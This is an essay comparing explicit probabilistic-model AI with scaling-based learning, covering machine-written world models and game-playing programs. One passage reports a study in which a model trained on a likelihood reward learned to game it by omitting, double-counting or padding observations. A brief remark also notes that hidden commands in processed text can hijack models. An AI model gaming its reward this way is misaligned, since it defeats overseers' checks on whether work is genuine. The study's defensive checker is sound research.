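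A generative model, such as the radar program, describes how causes produce data. If the operator installs a better radar, only the program's detection rate has to change, not its assumptions about aircraft. A network that maps screens directly to aircraft counts has no separate parameter for the detection rate, so it would normally need training on examples from the new radar.

Welling later co-wrote *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* with Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025). The paper quotes his original warning: "The trouble starts when we need to extrapolate." Interpolating means predicting cases that lie among those already seen, and extrapolating means predicting cases beyond them. Kutz and colleagues read Sutton's lesson as advice to collect so much data that every problem becomes interpolation, and they object that scientists often can't do this.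 Once people knew the laws of gravitation, they could plan a moon landing without any data from earlier landings.

They give a small demonstration. They trained a neural network 1,000 times, each time from different random starting values, to fit a noisy curve of the form

f(x) = A cos(Bx) + Cx + D

The training data covered values of x from 20 to 40, and the test covered 0 to 50. All the networks fitted the training data well, but their average error over the whole test range was about 67, with individual networks ranging from about 29 to 185. It was impossible to tell from the training data which networks would do badly.

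Someone who knew the formula would have to estimate only four numbers, and could then predict the curve at x = 0 or x = 50. But an explicit model also extrapolates its mistakes. Suppose the true curve had an extra term, 0.01(x − 30)², that the formula left out. Between 20 and 40 this term would never add more than 1, and noise could easily hide it, but at x = 0 it would add 9. The explicit model would miss this, and its predictions would still look sensible. Welling's argument therefore depends on having the right model, or at least one that is right about whatever changes outside the data.

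*Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, a post on the blog of the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, suggests a partial remedy. Many world models can fit the same limited data, so a system that relies on just one may be confident and wrong. A system that uses several can detect when their predictions differ, then act cautiously or collect more data. In the curve example, it could consider formulas with and without the extra term, and its uncertainty would grow as x moved away from the training range. It would still have no protection against a possibility that none of its models included.

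The post also argues that world models should be modular and represent causes, because causal relationships can still hold when other things change. Bengio helped create modern deep learning, and the post treats scaling as a way to support such models. Russell also sees a role for deep learning, which he told the senators can supply components of a more traditional system.

### Whether probabilistic programs are really hand-structured

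Premise 3 of the objection was that well-founded AI depends on the kind of built-in knowledge that lost. Its truth depends on whether "well-founded AI" means the programming language or the models that people write in it.

A probabilistic programming language can be as general as any other programming language. Church, for example, is built on an ordinary language and can express any random process that a computer can simulate. The main inference method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is also general. It is the random walk among explanations described earlier. Each step proposes a change, such as adding an aircraft, and accepts or rejects it depending partly on how probable the new explanation is compared with the old one. For BLOG, a language that Russell developed with his student Brian Milch and others, this procedure converges on the correct answer for any well-formed model under standard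 conditions.

This is a kind of search, and a probabilistic program also learns when it estimates a detection rate from data, so it uses both methods Sutton recommends. Somebody structures the particular model by hand, and would have to write a different one for earthquakes or medical records.

So premise 3 describes how people have usually built well-founded systems, but it doesn't follow from Russell's definition, which requires the parts of a system to stand for something definite. A machine could choose those parts, as long as people could then understand them.

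Keeping human knowledge out of the general inference machinery is harder in practice. Russell concedes in his article that generic inference was still too slow and that most real applications needed a *special-purpose proposal distribution*, a rule tailored to the problem for choosing which changes to try next. His group's system for detecting nuclear tests uses a special inference algorithm for this reason. A designer may therefore have to supply knowledge both in the model and in the method that searches for explanations.

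Russell also conceded that little was known about how to make structure learning computationally feasible. Structure learning means finding the form of a model from data, including its variables and how they relate. Without it, well-founded AI would still depend on hand-written models. A letter in Communications of the ACM, the magazine that printed the article, disagreed, pointing out that the field of statistical relational learning had already developed many algorithms for structure learning and efficient inference.

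Russell found that adding irrelevant objects to a problem can change the predictions of a Markov logic network, a popular tool for relational data, by any amount. So faster methods existed in 2015, but at least one of the best known lacked the clear meaning that Russell wants.

Even perfect structure learning might not satisfy Sutton, because he opposes building in objects at all. Russell designed BLOG on the principle that "the world has things in it", so objects are built into the language before any data is used. This is a weak assumption about the world, since the data can determine how many things there are and which observations come from the same thing, but it may suit some problems badly.

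Sutton isn't fully consistent on this point. He tells researchers not to build in symmetries, but he accepts convolution, which builds one in. If he allows that because it is simple and widely useful, Russell can defend building in objects for the same reason.

A language like Church is a better answer because it doesn't require objects. A machine could search through programs and introduce objects only where they help to explain the data, which would meet Sutton's demand that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us". But the machine might find an accurate program whose variables mean nothing to people, so it would be less certain that people could read the models. Russell's reply to premise 3 therefore works for the tools of well-founded AI, but whether it works for the models depends on progress in structure learning.

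### Russell's 2023 claims and later systems

In his testimony, Russell made several claims about language models that we can now check. He said that they could not add long numbers correctly, despite having been trained on millions of sums and hundreds of complete explanations of how to do them. He offered this as a reason to doubt how well they generalise from examples. He also said that they had difficulty devising complex plans. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, so Russell argued that it couldn't deliberate for long before answering. He added that it had no memory except the text it was processing.

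Developers have found ways around this limit, as addition shows. The first digit of a sum can depend on the last digits of the numbers being added, since 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999 but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. A language model normally writes the first digit first, but if it writes out its working, it can start from the right and carry one digit at a time. It goes through its layers again for every piece of text it writes, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 pieces of working performs a million layer computations before it answers. The model can also write a short program and have a computer run it. OpenAI made that option widely available to paying ChatGPT users in July 2023, the month Russell testified.

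His claim about addition is therefore out of date, and so is his claim that these systems can't deliberate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. Coding agents built on such models can now work on software for hours, keep notes in files and revise their plans.

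Russell's own group has also found planning in a neural network that nobody had programmed to plan. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner, Kapur, Russell and others, showed that a network trained to choose chess moves represents good future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice depends on them. Schmidt Sciences lists the paper under Russell's project.

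Russell did expect some of this. He warned the senators against complacency because many groups were trying to overcome these weaknesses, and he thought language models were probably one piece of general intelligence.

Other claims have held up better. Russell said that AI still needed a design that guarantees a consistent internal world model, citing invented facts and contradictory answers as evidence that language models lacked one. These problems persist. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 post from ICLR Blogposts, lists factual errors among the problems that researchers do not know how to fix. Another is that models don't reliably separate instructions from the text they are processing, which lets attackers hide commands in that text. Russell also asked for truly cumulative learning. Models can keep notes in files, which helps, but this is a limited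 substitute for a system that keeps learning from experience, which Sutton also wants.

The LIGO claim is partly out of date. Researchers already use language models to propose hypotheses, write code and analyse results, so they have more than the beginning of an idea of how these models could do science. But no language model has taken an instrument like LIGO from theory to a working observatory.

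Russell's most important forecast was that adding more data and computing power was unlikely "by itself" to lead to artificial general intelligence. In March 2025 he went further and told *New Scientist* that the benefits of conventional scaling had levelled off about a year earlier. AI has improved quickly since then, so whether he was right depends on what counts as scaling.

If it means training the same kind of model on more text, later progress doesn't refute him. Developers added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and gave models tools and more time to reason. They also kept choosing the training data carefully. Rogers asks why, if more computation is the solution, developers tune their data mixtures for benchmarks and models still do worse on data unlike their training data. Built-in structure can help too. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the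 Right Embeddings* (2024), Sean McLeish and colleagues marked each digit with its place in the number. A network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could then add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

Sutton's idea of scaling is broader. It includes any general method of search or learning that improves with computation, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both count. OpenAI found that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning about each question. Russell's sentence may still be true as he worded it, but the progress since 2023 fits Sutton's view better. Developers overcame several of the weaknesses that Russell had described to the Senate, and they did so without building their systems from explicit probabilistic models.

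## The case for having general methods write the models

The systems that lost in Sutton's history all had explicit structure that people had supplied, so the history alone can't show whether the structure or the human labour caused the losses. Some researchers think it was the human labour. They want a general method, usually a large language model, to write the explicit model, and an inference engine to compute answers from it. If this works, premise 3 of the objection fails, because well-founded AI would no longer depend on knowledge that people built in.

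*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* attributes the failure of older formal systems to the cost of human annotation and proposes using language models as the annotators. Their draft annotations are useful as long as a person can correct them faster than write them from scratch. In the paper's tests, a grammar produced the right logical form for all 33 sentences, whose ambiguities had already been resolved. When a language model tried to work out sentence structure directly, it attached only 12.4% of words correctly. The paper therefore uses the language model to resolve ambiguities and the grammar to produce the exact structure. But a person built that grammar, with help from language models, and 33 sentences is a tiny test.

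Having machines write the models saves human labour, but this addresses only part of Sutton's case. He also argues that the world is too complex for simple descriptions. If he is right, a short, readable program will be misspecified whether a person or a machine writes it, so machine-written models must also be accurate.

### From a sentence to a probability

Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, show how a language model and a probabilistic program can divide the work. Their first example is a tug-of-war tournament. A friend reports that Josh beat Lio, then beat Alex, and then beat the two of them together. Would a newcomer called Gabe beat Josh? The system answers in four steps:

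1. A person writes a general model of tug-of-war in Church. Each player's strength comes from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Each player also has a laziness between 0 and 1, which is the chance of not pulling at full strength in a given match.
2. Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on source code, receives this model, a few example translations and the friend's sentences. It turns each report into a line of code that the simulated tournament must satisfy, and the question into a line that asks for a result.
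3. The inference engine makes up tournaments at random and throws away those that contradict the reports, until it has 1,000 left.
4. It counts how often Gabe beats Josh in the remaining tournaments.

The answer was 23.9%, or 239 tournaments in 1,000. The engine also estimated Josh's strength at a little less than one standard deviation above average, so somewhat below 70.

The friend then reports that Gabe has beaten Josh after all. The estimate of Gabe's strength goes down if the friend adds that Josh tends to slack off, because Josh may not have tried hard, and goes up if Josh is rarely lazy. This pattern of reasoning follows from Bayes' rule and the model, without anyone having programmed it. Codex also turned vague words into numbers that a reader who disagrees can find and change, such as a strength above 60 for "pretty strong" and a laziness above 0.9 for "real slackers".

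A person wrote the tug-of-war model, though, so Codex was only translating. Later in the paper, Codex also writes new concepts and whole models, but Wong and colleagues present all of this as illustration.

### Writing the whole model on demand

Two years later, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, had Llama-3.1-70B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, write the entire program and compared the answers with people's. It first translated the reports and questions into code that referred to functions that didn't exist yet. Next it wrote eight English descriptions of what might matter, for example that stronger athletes row faster, each with a list of which variables depend on which. It scored these descriptions, kept the best one, and wrote a probabilistic program that defined all the missing functions. An inference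 engine then computed the answers.

The test covered tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants read the results of a small tournament and answered eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular matches, and who would win a new match. They gave five guesses per question, which let them express uncertainty. The researchers ran three experiments:

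- In the first, 78 people read a detailed explanation of how strength and effort determine the result.
- In the second, 80 people read only a brief description and had to fill in the rest.
- In the third, 20 people judged tournaments to which others had added remarks of their own, such as that an athlete had taken an energy drink or pulled a muscle.

The program's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They were closer to people's answers than Llama's own were, whether Llama answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, where no model written in advance could have included all the remarks. It was also larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war. Psychologists have often written about tug-of-war, and Llama had probably been trained on text about it. In biathlon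 the two approaches did about equally well.

Wong and colleagues noticed that Llama on its own overreacted to surprises. When a usually slower athlete won once, Llama sometimes rated that athlete as stronger, despite all the earlier results. The program explicitly included the possibility that an athlete had a bad day, so a single upset changed its estimates less.

These results measure agreement with people, and the athletes had no true strength to check judgments against. A system that judged better than people would have scored worse. The third experiment was also small, with nine tournaments in two sports. So the study is better evidence about how people think than about how capable such systems can become.

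It also shows how much help the language model needed. Its instructions included complete example programs for other sports, and the programs it wrote often followed them too closely. It couldn't handle a remark like "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it functions for events that come before or after others. It used these functions well but struggled to invent such building blocks itself. The researchers supplied less structure than an ordinary probabilistic program needs, but that still included some of the hardest parts.

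### Programs that simulate a game

In another line of work, language models write simulators. A *code world model* is a program that computes what happens after each possible action in a game or other environment. A planner then tries out actions in the program before acting in the environment itself.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Google DeepMind and described it in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. It plays a few games at random, then gives the records of those games and the written rules to a language model, which writes the simulator in Python. Automatic tests compare the simulator with the recorded games and return any errors to the language model, which revises the code until it passes or the budget runs out. For card games, the language model also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen. The planner plays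 out many continuations in the simulator and favours the moves that lead to the best results.

The researchers compared this with letting Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model, choose the moves itself. They tested ten games, four of them invented for the study, and the code world model matched or beat Gemini in nine. Lehrach and colleagues point out that if the simulator is correct, more search time brings play closer to optimal. The explicit model therefore lets the system use more computation, which is what Sutton asks of a method.

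A small experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) separates the value of planning from the value of an accurate model. Agents planned a few moves ahead in one simple environment, using different ways of predicting the consequences:

| How the agent chose its actions | Score | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Three moves ahead, in code the language model had written | 7.5 | 0.03 |
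| Three moves ahead, in the true environment | 7.5 | 0.00 |
| Simple rule, no planning | 5.0 | 0.00 |
| Random actions (average) | 3.8 | – |
| Two moves ahead, with the language model predicting each step | 0.0 | 85.85 |

Planning with the written code worked as well as planning with the real environment. Planning with the language model's own predictions was worse than acting at random, and took almost a minute and a half. According to the paper, the planner couldn't read some of the language model's replies and treated them as if nothing had happened, so the zero may exaggerate how badly the model predicts. The unreadable replies don't affect the speed difference. Once the language model has written the code, a computer can run it thousands of times with almost no computation.

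Games and toy environments suit this approach because short programs can describe them exactly. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledged that code alone often fails to cover everything that can happen in an environment, and that earlier systems had combined it with other techniques. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses WorldCoder, an early system of this kind that learned from less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning needs. According to the survey, simulators written by language models are unlikely to be better than those written by human experts. If so, having machines write the models would make them less work to build, but wouldn't raise the limit on performance that Sutton complains about.

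### A missing rule

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) repeated the basic result with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models. In Connect Four, a planner using a simulator written by the language model beat the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. He then asked whether a simulator that passes its tests is good enough to plan with.

Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak rule to a small board game. The rule decided only 2.5% of games between players who moved at random, but about half of those between competent players. A simulator without the rule could pass every test, because the tests came from random games. It also agreed with the real game in more than 98% of the positions that the planner considered. Yet a planner using this simulator won only 40.4% of games against an opponent that planned with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% in an equal match. To measure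 this difference precisely, he used a hand-built simulator that played like the machine-written one.

He derives a formula for the expected harm from a missing rule:

expected harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here c is the harm from not knowing the rule, r is the chance that a random game reveals it, and N is the number of test games. With c at 9.1 percentage points and r at 0.025, twenty test games miss the rule 60% of the time, so the expected harm is about 5.5 points. With two hundred games, it is less than 0.1 points. But if a rule shows up in only one random game in 10,000, two hundred games will miss it 98% of the time.

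A gap still has to be repaired after it is found. When the written rules left out the tiebreak, the language models failed to infer it even from examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating written rules into code rather than inferring them from evidence. This is one author's preprint about a rule he designed to be easy to miss, so it doesn't show that language models can never infer rules. But Lehrach's system also received the rules in writing, so much of the success of code world models may come from human rulebooks, which don't exist for the economy or the immune system.

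Testing on games between skilled players would expose such errors sooner. In another game that Aguilar Martín designed, replacing one of 2,000 random test games with a game played by a trusted planner revealed a fault that the others had missed. But the planner already had the correct rules, and in most practical problems the people checking a model don't have a correct one to compare it with.

### Finding a model in data

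For the third view to work outside games, a language model has to find structure that nobody has described to it. Statistics is a good test because statisticians start with data and look for a model to explain it.

In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (2024), Michael Li, Emily Fox and Noah Goodman had a language model write statistical models. The language model proposes a probabilistic program, and inference software fits it to the data. The language model then examines where the fitted program's predictions go wrong, criticises the program in English, and uses the criticism to propose a better one. Li, Fox and Goodman report that the method found models on a par with those of human experts, and extended some classic models in ways people could interpret.

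*RefineStat* (2025) uses smaller language models and evaluates their programs with standard statistical checks instead of the models' own criticism. If a program fails a check, the system rewrites the program's prior or the part that links hidden causes to data. In some cases the results matched those of GPT-4 and of programs written by hand by developers. Loula Guimarães de Campos (2025), in *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming*, steers a language model while it writes, so that the program satisfies given rules of grammar and meaning. In these studies, language models have matched skilled modellers on particular problems, and if Sutton's lesson holds, they should eventually surpass them.

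To get there, developers would probably train language models specifically to write good programs, but the models could learn to earn the reward without doing so. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write programs that explained three yes-or-no observations, such as three coin tosses. The reward was the probability that each program reported for the data. The model soon learned to write programs that reported high numbers without explaining the observations.

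For example, suppose a coin is tossed three times and comes up heads, heads, tails. A program that treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely gives this sequence a probability of 1/12. A program that leaves out the tosses gives it a score of 1, because nothing in the program is compared with the data. Across the eight possible sequences, the first program's probabilities add up to 1, but the second program's scores add up to 8, so they aren't probabilities. Other programs inflated their scores by counting an observation twice or adding an arbitrary bonus.

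Such tricks appeared within the first few training steps in both runs. Karwowski and colleagues responded with a restricted programming language, and they prove that no program written in it can cheat in this way. Their practical checker rejected all 20 examples of cheating they gave it and accepted one honest program. A single acceptance is little evidence of how often the checker would reject good models. Still, the result favours explicit models in one respect, because a machine can check a program's form before anybody relies on it, which is much harder with a neural network's parameters. The checker can't tell whether a program is true, so it would accept the original radar program despite its limit of two aircraft.

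### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants general methods to do the inference as well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world to explain the data. Another would answer questions by weighting many theories by their probability.

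The plan relies on *amortised inference*, which means training a neural network once to give approximate posteriors quickly, instead of computing each from scratch. In the radar example with two blips, the prior multiplied by the likelihood was 0.3735 for two aircraft and 0.045 for one, so a well-trained network would propose two aircraft about 8.3 times as often as one. Training can correct the network whenever its proposals depart from such ratios, without adding up the products for all possible theories. Exact inference is so hard because it requires that sum even when there are too many theories to list.

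With more training, the network's proposals should come closer to the correct posterior, so Bengio expects the system to improve with more computation, as Sutton's general methods do. He also expects it to become safer, because it wouldn't rely on a single theory. But the posterior depends on a prior and on the language in which the system states its theories, and people would choose both. Training also can't correct for a good theory that the network never proposes.

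Researchers have tested parts of this on small problems. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022), Tristan Deleu, Bengio and others trained a network to propose diagrams of cause and effect. Five variables allow 29,281 such diagrams, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and the network's estimate came close to it. Others have trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to make Bayesian predictions on tables of data without writing out a theory. Scientist AI as a whole was a proposal when Bengio published it, and nobody could check its posterior over theories of the world by listing them all.

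### Whether the written model adds accuracy

A program written by a language model contains only information from the language model, its instructions and the data. It can still give better answers, because knowing the rules of a game is much easier than working out their consequences twenty moves ahead. This explanation fits the evidence. The written model helped most in games, where the rules were available and the consequences were hard to compute, and less clearly in the sports judgements, where the main difficulty was deciding what mattered.

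It is uncertain whether the advantage will last as language models improve. Wong and colleagues didn't test the strongest reasoning models. They expect those models to be better both at answering directly and at writing programs, and they don't predict which effect will be larger. The 29–1 result in Connect Four is more recent, but direct play cost at most about half a cent per game, which allowed little extended reasoning before each move.

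In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) argues that explicit reasoning will matter less as learned models become richer. Drivers need traffic lights because they can't track every vehicle at a junction. Cars that could predict each other's movements wouldn't need them. On this account, a simplified model with explicit reasoning was always a way to cope with limited computation. The argument is plausible for driving, where the rich model contains the information that the light summarises. It is weaker for chess or tug-of-war, because a player who knows the rules perfectly still has to look ahead.

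Most of these experiments also compare a written program with a language model that isn't allowed to use one. Current language models can write and run code, so a fairer comparison would be with a system that is free to write a simulator when that helps and to answer directly when it doesn't. Such a system could do anything the program-writing system does, so good results for written models can't show that a system restricted to them would keep up. They do show that explicit models are useful tools for a general system. The capability gap between the restricted and general systems would depend on how often answering without an explicit model is better.

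### Whether people can still read the models

Even if the models are accurate, Russell needs people to be able to understand them. In the 2025 study, one participant said that a canoeist called Quinn was a newcomer. Llama wrote a program that defined an inexperienced canoeist as someone whose strength and effort both fall below certain thresholds. Anyone who reads this line can see the mistake, because the definition rules out a strong, eager beginner and leaves out paddling technique. The mistake would have been harder to find from Llama's answer alone. But a reader who looked only at the function's name, "inexperienced_canoe_racer", would have missed it too.

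Reading the models takes time. SmartBear, a company that sells code review tools, recommends, based on a study at Cisco Systems, that people review no more than about 400 lines at a sitting and no faster than 500 lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour, a 10,000-line model takes 25 hours to read. A system that writes a new 100-line model for each question and answers 1,000 questions a day produces 250 hours of reading every day. People could read a sample, or have software check the rest for particular faults, as Karwowski's checker does. They could also keep one large model and review only the changes, but then the system could no longer write a new model for each situation.

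Omissions are harder to find than errors. The simulator without the tiebreak rule contained no false line, so only someone who knew the game well would have noticed that the rule was missing. As machines begin to model things that people understand poorly, fewer readers will be able to notice such omissions.

Sun expects symbols to survive mainly as an interface, in the form of specifications, contracts and explanations that help people supervise AI. He says these needn't mirror how the system computes its answers. Russell asks for more, because he wants to derive a system's behaviour from its parts. A machine-written probabilistic program meets this demand for the step from model to answer, since the program produces the 23.9%. The earlier step, in which a neural network writes the program, remains as opaque as anything else a language model does.

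## What the record in games shows

Games test the objection's first premise most cleanly, because two programs can play each other until one is clearly better. Sutton's leading examples are chess and Go, where he says researchers spent enormous effort on using human knowledge to avoid search. He is right that learning has replaced human judgement of which positions are good. But the search itself still relies heavily on human design, and in NetHack, which he doesn't discuss, hand-written programs beat the learned ones.

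### Deep Blue and its 8,000 features

A chess program traditionally has two main parts, a search and an *evaluation function*. The search tries out moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. It can rarely reach the end of the game, so the evaluation function scores each position where the search stops by how good it looks.

Some researchers hoped that enough knowledge would make a large search unnecessary. David Wilkins's chess program PARADISE (1980) analyzed a position using hand-written patterns and plans, then examined only tens or hundreds of positions to confirm its choice. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, examined 100 to 200 million positions a second on specially built chips. According to Sutton, most computer-chess researchers were dismayed and objected that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people play.

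Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, wrote in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position and that they had set most of the weights by hand, which makes it a clear case of hand-structured design. Grandmasters helped prepare its opening moves, and Sutton notes that learning did not play a big role in the program. Because Deep Blue combined search with knowledge, the match supports premise 1 only by comparison with programs like PARADISE, which used knowledge in place of search.

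### AlphaZero and the change in Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions by playing against itself. It started with the rules of chess and a neural network that played at random. For each position, the network estimated who would win and how promising each move was, and a tree search used these estimates to decide which sequences of moves to explore. DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search preferred and the result of the game. A better network made the next search better, which produced better training data.

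*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), by David Silver, Thomas Hubert and colleagues, reports 1,000 chess games between AlphaZero and a champion version of Stockfish, an open-source program with a hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. It examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, so better judgement more than made up for the smaller search.

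Stockfish's developers adopted a learned evaluation in 2020, using a type of small network that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a few of this network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, which keeps the search fast. The developers reported that Stockfish 12 won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. In February 2024 they removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. They train the network largely on positions from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

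*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks Stockfish 17 as the strongest chess engine. So as of late 2025, the leading program combined a learned evaluation with a search that people had engineered in detail. Stockfish stops examining a line once it finds a reply so good that the opponent would never allow the line, and it spends less time on moves that an initial ordering ranks low. Developers propose such rules, test each one in thousands of games played on volunteers' computers, and keep those that help.

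Leela's search is smaller and slower than Stockfish's, but its much larger network sometimes evaluates a position better. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela drew from a lost position by building a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break. Stockfish had examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the game as an easy win for itself. Leela's builders picked this game as an illustration, so it isn't evidence that Leela is stronger overall, but it suggests that a fast search can miss things that a larger learned evaluation would catch.

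### Chess without explicit search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes an attempt to replace search, as well as the evaluation function, with learning. DeepMind researchers trained a network with 270 million parameters on 10 million games in which Stockfish had estimated the value of each legal move. The network chooses a move without trying out any continuations. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is very strong, but only about 2,300 against other programs.

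The network needed no search during play because it was trained on the results of Stockfish's searches, which is the same idea as amortised inference. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of the about 15 billion estimates in the training data, a total of roughly 24 years on a single processor. The researchers also found that the network could play indecisively when several moves were clearly winning, so they used Stockfish to choose between them.

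Leela's network can play without search too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) rates one version at grandmaster level, although its builders trained it on games played with tree search. The study's own match was a modest test because the opponent, who lost 5–0, was rated only a little above 2,100, and the grandmaster title requires 2,500. Such a network may still do something like search internally, since Russell's group found learned look-ahead in a Leela network.

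Explicit search keeps an advantage in unfamiliar positions because it needs only the rules, which apply in every position. The 2025 study of chess transformers also tested its network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start. The network adapted to some extent, but it played worse than programs that searched.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Computers took longer to master Go, partly because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo started from human knowledge. Its first network learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong players, and its inputs included hand-written features, such as whether a well-known sequence of moves would capture a stone. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself.

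AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games or hand-written features. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues report that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol. They also trained a network of the same design on human games. In a clear example of Sutton's cycle, that network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

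MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020), did without the rules as well. One part of its network turns the current board into a list of numbers. Another predicts how these numbers will change after a move, and a third uses them to estimate who will win and which moves are promising. The search can therefore look ahead without rules for how the pieces move. MuZero was still given the legal moves in the actual position and the final result of each game. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and also learned 57 Atari games.

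| Program | Human games | Judgement of positions | Rules inside the search | Design of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Used for openings | Hand-written | Given | By people |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Used for training | Learned, with some hand-written features | Given | By people |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | None | Learned | Given | By people |
| MuZero (2020) | None | Learned | Learned | By people |

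### Why both sides claim AlphaGo

In his Senate testimony, Russell called AlphaGo "a traditional game-playing system" that explores a tree of future moves and uses neural networks to choose branches and evaluate positions. He traced it back to Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to beat its creator and appeared on television in 1956. Sutton presents the history of computer Go as a success for search and learning by self-play. They don't disagree about how AlphaGo works, but Russell emphasizes the structure that people designed, while Sutton emphasizes that people stopped building in knowledge of Go.

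The design matters a great deal. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played alone, a gap that, taken literally, would mean odds of about 200,000 to one. People supplied the tree search, as they did for every program in the table. But tree search contains nothing about Go. It gives a program a way to look for good moves without building in opinions about which moves are good, and it is one of the two methods that Sutton recommends. AlphaGo is therefore not a counterexample to the bitter lesson.

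AlphaGo also has some of what Russell wants. Its designers could say what each component was for, and every state its search considered was an arrangement of stones on a board, but they could not say why the network preferred one position to another. MuZero has separate parts too, but it is further from Russell's goal. Nothing requires the numbers in its model of the game to correspond to stones or pieces, so people can't read the model.

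However, MuZero gained little strength in board games from learning the rules. It needed to learn them for Atari, where nobody had given it a simulator to search with. In chess, a designer loses almost no playing strength by keeping the exact, readable rules, as Stockfish still does. Learned evaluation made programs much stronger, but nobody can read it. This is awkward for Russell, because a system can have a perfectly clear model of what is possible and still depend on an opaque judgement of what is good.

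### NetHack, where hand-written programs won

NetHack is an old computer game in which the player explores more than 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and returns to the surface. Every game has a new dungeon, and a character who dies cannot come back. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps.

In 2021 the NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted a NetHack contest, with separate prizes for neural agents and for *symbolic* ones, whose rules people write by hand. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report 631 submissions. Each entry in the final phase played 4,096 games with a rotating set of characters. Symbolic programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, RAPH. RAPH was a hybrid that had learned how to fight but relied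 on hand-written code for almost everything else. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, report a larger gap between symbolic and neural agents, more than fourfold, perhaps because they left hybrids out.

AutoAscend's programmers built it from what they already knew about NetHack. They divided the game into strategies that can interrupt each other. The program explores until it detects a monster, then fights, but stops to heal if it is badly hurt. In combat it scores 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and takes the one with the highest score. It eats fresh corpses when they are safe, then the rations in its bag. If it is about to faint from hunger, it prays, but at most once every 500 turns.

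Hambro and colleagues offer several reasons why such programs won. People could easily write a strategy as code and decide when to use it. Learning agents had to discover strategies by trial and error, choosing among many actions with few rewards to guide them. They also struggled to connect actions with much later consequences, and researchers had no obvious way to give them the advice players had collected on the NetHack Wiki.

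This is an exception to premise 1, but a limited one. A median of 5,300 is only just above a beginner's score, and no program came close to winning the game. Many entrants chased points instead of progress, and some kept weak characters on the upper levels, where fewer dangerous monsters appear. The learned agents also had less computing power than AlphaZero. The leading fully neural team trained each of its agents for 10 billion steps on 16 graphics processors, whereas DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's training games. AutoAscend is a collection of rules with no probabilistic model, so its win is better evidence for hand-structured design in general than for Russell's version of it.

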